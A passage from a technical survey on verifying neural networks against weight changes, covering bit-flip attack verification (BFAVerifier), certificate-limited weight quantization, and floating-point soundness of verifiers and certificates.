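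No useful box can cover a sign-bit flip. The box would have to span 128 steps, which would let every weight in the layer become zero. The layer would then pass on nothing about the image, and the network would give every image the same answer, so such a box cannot have valid certificates for images with different answers. The problem is worse for networks that store weights as 32-bit floating-point numbers, because a flip in the exponent can turn 0.078125 into a number with 38 digits.

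The 2020 theorem also covers a set of weight changes that suits bit flips better. With p = 1, it limits the total change to each neuron's weights, so a neuron can have one large error or many small ones. The pre-activation then moves by at most ε times the largest input, rather than ε times the sum of the inputs as with the box. For a neuron with a thousand inputs of size 1, one weight can therefore change a thousand times as much under the same limit on the pre-activation. This set still allows a large error in every neuron of the layer at once. The attack experiment used only the box.

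### Checking bit flips directly

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) model bit flips directly in *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks*. For their tool, BFAVerifier, they assume that an attacker can alter any one weight or bias by flipping up to a set number of its bits. One way to do this is a Rowhammer attack, which accesses rows of a memory chip so often that electrical charge leaks and bits flip in neighbouring rows. According to Zhang and colleagues, the most common tools can typically cause only one flip.

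BFAVerifier checks the parameters one at a time. It replaces each parameter with two intervals, one for positive and one for negative values, that together contain every value the flips can produce. It then bounds the class scores by enclosing ReLU between straight lines, much as CROWN does. If the bounds are too loose to prove safety, it splits the interval in half and tries again. It puts any parameters it still can't prove safe into a mixed-integer linear program, in which yes-or-no variables select one parameter and one of its possible flipped values. Solving this program gives an exact answer, given enough time. Because the flipped values form a finite list, the problem is NP-complete, so it is probably easier than the one in Wurm's theorem, where several weights vary continuously.

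Using the bounds takes much less computation than checking each bit flip separately. On a sample of parameters from 8-bit networks, BFAVerifier's first stage took about 15 hours of GPU time, compared with 488 for separate checks, and proved at least as many parameters safe.

Zhang and colleagues ran the complete method on small MNIST networks with three or five hidden layers of 10, 30 or 50 neurons. They tested each network on 20 unaltered images, allowing a single bit flip in the 8-bit weights. Of the 120 cases, the tool proved 51 safe and found a flip that changed the answer in the other 69. The network with five layers of 30 neurons was safe on all 20 images, while the one with five layers of 50 could be made to change its answer on every image.

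Two larger networks, with three and five layers of 100 neurons and up to 130,000 parameters, did better. No single flip could change the answer on any of the 20 images tested on each, and the proof took about 12 minutes per image. A box certificate could never cover changes this large, but this proof can because only one parameter changes at a time.

For one fixed image, there is a simpler way to get the same result, which is to run the network once for every possible flip. A network with 110,000 8-bit parameters needs about 880,000 runs, which is practical at this size. BFAVerifier is more valuable when the image can also vary within a range, because then there are too many combinations to try. Including such ranges and up to four flips per parameter, the two larger networks gave 720 tasks. BFAVerifier proved 612 safe, found successful attacks in 20, and ran out of time on 88 after an hour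 each. (The published table counts all 360 tasks for the smaller of the two as solved, but 34 of them timed out.)

Networks for ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft on avoiding collisions, fared much worse. Zhang and colleagues tested whether safety properties that hold when the memory is intact still hold after bits flip in one parameter. They proved that the property holds in 14 of 165 tasks, found a successful attack in 133, and left 18 undecided. The parameters that the bounds could not prove safe were most common in the early layers of these networks, but in the middle layers of the small MNIST networks. This difference is another reason to doubt that a general rule can predict which layers are vulnerable.

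In most of these networks, the bounds proved over 99% of the parameters safe even when the network as a whole failed. Engineers could therefore add error protection only to the rest. This defence assumes that flips hit one parameter at a time. If two are hit at once, the 110,000-parameter network has about six billion pairs to check, and Zhang and colleagues leave grouping them efficiently to future work.

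## Does the certificate make rounded weights safe?

Quantization, unlike a bit flip, is a change the network's owner can plan. Weng and colleagues proposed using certified radii in that planning to limit how far rounding may move each weight.

### The grid and the limit

Each layer has its own grid, with spacing q. At d bits, the allowed values are

−2^(d−2)·q, …, −2q, −q, 0, q, 2q, …, 2^(d−2)·q.

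This gives 9 values at 4 bits, 33 at 6 bits and 129 at 8 bits. The hardware stores q once per layer and a small whole number for each weight.

The simplest way to quantize is to round every weight to the nearest grid value, but this ignores the effect on the network's answers. A better way is to search for the spacings and grid values that minimise the training loss, a measure of the network's errors on its training images. Weng and colleagues add a limit to this search: no rounded weight may differ from its original value by more than a threshold set for each layer. The threshold is a percentile, by default the median, of the layer's certified radii for 100 training images.

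An extra limit can't lower the smallest possible loss, since it only removes candidates. But they argue that no practical search finds that smallest loss. The problem is non-convex, so a search tends to settle in a local minimum, a solution that no small change improves. A search limited to the area near the original weights, which already work well, may settle in a better one. They also expect such solutions to do better on new images from the same source.

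### Three alternating steps

Gradient descent can't work on rounded weights directly, because a tiny change to a weight usually leaves its rounded value the same. The alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM) avoids this problem by keeping two copies of the weights, one continuous and one rounded, and penalising the difference between them. For each weight, C is the original value, G is the continuous copy in units of q, and V is the whole number that will replace it. The optimiser also keeps a running record U of the difference between G and V, and a constant ρ sets the strength of the penalty.

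The first step adjusts G by gradient descent to lower the sum of the training loss of a network with weights qG and a penalty that grows as G moves away from V (with a correction for U). Whenever qG is further from C than the threshold allows, the optimiser moves it back to the edge of the permitted range.

Next, the optimiser adjusts q to lower the training loss, again keeping qG within the threshold. Finally, it rounds G + U/ρ to the nearest whole number on the grid, which becomes the new V. It then adds ρ(G − V) to U, so that a lasting disagreement pulls harder in the next round. (The paper prints a minus sign before U/ρ in the rounding step, but the function it minimises requires a plus.)

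Leng, Dou and colleagues (2017), in *Extremely Low Bit Neural Network*, had already used ADMM for quantization. Their grid consists of zero and scaled powers of two, so hardware can replace multiplication with bit shifts, which take less computation. They fit the scale to the weights by alternating between two steps: assigning each weight to its nearest grid value and computing the scale that minimizes the squared error. Weng and colleagues instead choose the spacing by its effect on the training loss. Leng and colleagues also set no limit on how far a weight may move. With seven grid values, they matched the full-precision accuracy (60.0%) of AlexNet, an image classifier, on the large ImageNet collection.

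### Accuracy after rounding

Weng and colleagues tested fully connected networks with 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 layers at 4, 6 and 8 bits, on the same four collections of small images as in their attack experiment. For an 8-layer network on SVHN, the limit raised test accuracy by around 10% and brought it close to the accuracy before quantization. The choice of percentile made little difference, apart from a slight decline above the 90th. Results for a 6-layer network at 6 bits show what happens with looser limits:

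| Threshold | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Smallest of the 100 radii | 83.4% |
| Largest of the 100 radii | 83.0% |
| 2 × the largest | 82.7% |
| 5 × the largest | 78.6% |
| 10 × the largest | 76.1% |

They also compared their optimiser, with and without the limit, against Leng and colleagues' method on MNIST-Fashion and SVHN, starting from the same trained weights. Their optimiser reached higher training accuracy even without the limit, and adding the limit raised both training and test accuracy. The gain in training accuracy supports their account of the search, because a limit that only prevented overfitting would not be expected to improve the fit to the training images.

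The experiments give less reason to think the limit has to come from a certificate. Doubling the largest radius lowered accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points. The limit may help simply because it keeps the search close to weights that already work. If so, any limit of roughly the right size would do.

### Is the rounded network certified?

Weng and colleagues' formulas imply that the rounded network generally lies outside the certified region, although they call their method "certified weight quantization".

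The default threshold is the median of the radii for 100 training images, so a weight change within it may exceed what the method has proved safe for about half of them. Using the smallest radius would avoid this, and in the 6-layer test it gave the best accuracy in the table. Even then, the proof would cover only those 100 images.

Each radius also applies only when one layer changes and the others keep their original weights, but quantization rounds every layer. Changes that are each within their own layer's radius can together change the answer. Suppose the cat score is the product of two weights in successive layers, both equal to 1, and the dog score is fixed at 0.5. Either weight can fall by 0.4 on its own without changing the answer, but if both do, the cat score drops to 0.36 and the answer becomes dog.

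The coarseness of the grid also limits how small the rounding threshold t can be. Suppose a layer's weights fill the range from −w to w without large gaps. Each grid value can replace only weights within t of it, a stretch of length 2t. Nine values cover at most 18t, and the weights span 2w, so t must be at least w/9. At 6 bits the minimum is w/33, and at 8 bits it is w/129. For each certified radius from the attack experiment on the 10-layer MNIST network, the next table gives the largest w for which rounding could stay within that radius.

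| Bits | Largest w at layer 7 | Largest w at layer 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.000018 | 0.075 |
| 6 | 0.000066 | 0.27 |
| 8 | 0.00026 | 1.07 |

8-bit rounding could plausibly stay within the radius at the output layer, but almost certainly not at layer 7. A standard way of initialising a ReLU layer with 1,000 inputs gives its weights a typical size of about 0.045, more than a hundred times the largest w in that column. The paper doesn't give the radii for the quantized networks, but the bounds loosen in the same way in any deep network.

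When the threshold is below the minimum, no grid satisfies it. The optimiser still returns a rounded network, because it applies the limit only to the continuous copy. For example, if the original weight is 0.3, the threshold is 0.01 and the grid spacing is 0.2, the continuous copy has to stay between 0.29 and 0.31. The nearest grid values are 0.2 and 0.4, so rounding moves the weight by ten times the threshold. The rounded weights would meet the limit if the two copies ended up equal, but they can't if the permitted range contains no grid value.

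A threshold of a few millionths barely lets the continuous copy change, so in early layers the method probably comes close to rounding the original weights. That would help explain why the smallest and largest radii give nearly the same accuracy.

Running a finished quantized network once on a known image shows whether it still gives the right answer, without a certificate. A certificate is useful when the final weights are still undecided or when the guarantee must cover untested inputs.

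### Treating rounding as an interval

If the final weights are undecided, one can give each weight an interval containing every value it might take after rounding. Tumlin and colleagues do this in their tests of star sets, where they treat perturbations of 0.05%, 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.4% of a layer's weight range as rounding to 10, 9, 8 and 7 bits. By the same measure, the 2020 grid is coarser than its bit counts suggest, since its 129 values at 8 bits correspond to about 0.39% of the range and its 9 values at 4 bits to about 5.6%. Tumlin and colleagues perturb one layer at a time, so their tests don't certify a fully quantized network either.

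For rounding to the nearest value, a proof only needs to cover weight changes of up to half a rounding step in either direction. To cover any mixture of rounding up and down, it must allow changes of up to a full step. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) showed in *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization* that the choice of rounding directions alone can plant harmful behaviour.

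### Proofs about the arithmetic that hardware uses

Even a proof that covers every rounded weight may not describe the computation the device performs. The 2020 bounds assume exact real arithmetic, while most hardware uses floating-point arithmetic, which rounds each result to a fixed number of significant digits. For example, adding 1 to 2²⁴ and then subtracting 2²⁴ gives 0 in 32-bit arithmetic but 1 in 64-bit arithmetic. The order of additions, which varies between devices and software libraries, can also change a result.

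Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) tested existing verifiers on this in *No Soundness in the Real World*. They built MNIST networks with hidden behaviour that depends on the precision or the order of the arithmetic. One network classified 98.11% of test images correctly at one precision and 0.11% at the other. They ran eight verifiers, some in several configurations, and every configuration missed the hidden behaviour in the precision test and in the hardest of the order tests. In their view, a proof about a deployed network must rest on strong assumptions about the environment the network runs in. For example, if a device's order of operations is fixed and known, bounds that follow the same order and rounding rules are valid for that device.

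Those networks were built to deceive, but rounding can also produce false certificates in ordinary ones. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) searched three ordinary image classifiers for false certificates against input changes, and found them only for changes of about two millionths or less, far below the sizes that users care about. An adversary who controls the weights can cause false certificates for larger changes. Murray altered an MNIST network by adding large constants that cancel in exact arithmetic but leave rounding errors behind. The altered network kept 98.33% accuracy, and a formally verified certifier approved 9,549 of the 10,000 test images, but 24 of those certificates were false at the standard radius.

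The certified weight changes in early layers are about two millionths, so rounding could matter there even without an adversary. Murray cites a result by Beuzeville and colleagues that the output a network computes with rounding is the exact output of a slightly perturbed network. For a 32-bit sum of 1,000 products, rounding is equivalent to changing each weight by at most about 0.006%. For a weight of 0.045, that is 0.0000027, which is more than the certified radius of 0.000002 at layer 7 on MNIST. Actual errors are much smaller because they mostly cancel, but this isn't guaranteed, so a proof has to allow for the worst case.

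Murray corrects for rounding error by subtracting a bound on it from the margin before certifying an input. On MNIST, this reduced the share of certified images only from 95.74% to 95.50%. On CIFAR-10, the share fell from 46.12% to 18.90%, though using measurements from a more precise run before deployment raised it to 32.95%. With 16-bit floating-point numbers, the method certified nothing, so the guarantee is hardest to get in the low-precision formats that quantization is meant to exploit. A certificate for weights could use the same correction, provided the bound held for every weight setting in the box.

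Another approach is to verify the program that runs the network. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tested general software verifiers on 912 such tasks. In their basic configurations, ESBMC answered 162 correctly, the most of any verifier that gave no wrong answers, while CBMC answered 371 correctly but 121 wrongly. In *VNN-LIB 2.0*, Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) present a revised language for verification problems. It requires users to declare when a proof may treat a floating-point network as a function of real numbers, which at least makes that assumption visible.

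Fixed-point arithmetic, which represents numbers as whole multiples of a fixed step, is a more promising target. Szász and colleagues mention it as a route to valid proofs because its rounding error has a known limit. Tumlin and colleagues don't model it yet, but Debbas, Goubault and Putot do in *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026). They take the quantized weights as given and bound how far the quantized network's scores can differ from the original's over a whole region of inputs when every layer is quantized.

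In these networks, each hidden neuron rounds its result to a whole number and clamps it between zero and a maximum. Debbas and colleagues enclose the two operations together between two parallel lines, much as the 2020 method encloses ReLU. They then track the possible values with zonotopes, which resemble star sets without the extra inequalities, or with a tighter version that restores some of them. If no score can differ by more than g between the two networks, and the original network's margin exceeds 2g throughout the region, both networks must give the same answer there.

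On the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, the tighter version produced error ranges 70–85% narrower than those of an earlier tool, QEBVerif, for the two smallest input regions. For larger regions, QEBVerif's ranges were narrower. The plain version ran nearly 300 times faster than QEBVerif on average.

When no such proof covers all inputs, a check during use can help. In *Quantization with Guaranteed Floating-Point Neural Network Classifications*, Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2025) compute a bound on how confident the classification can be when the quantized network disagrees with the original. Their system uses this bound to detect possible disagreements as inputs arrive, and corrects the answer to match the original network's.
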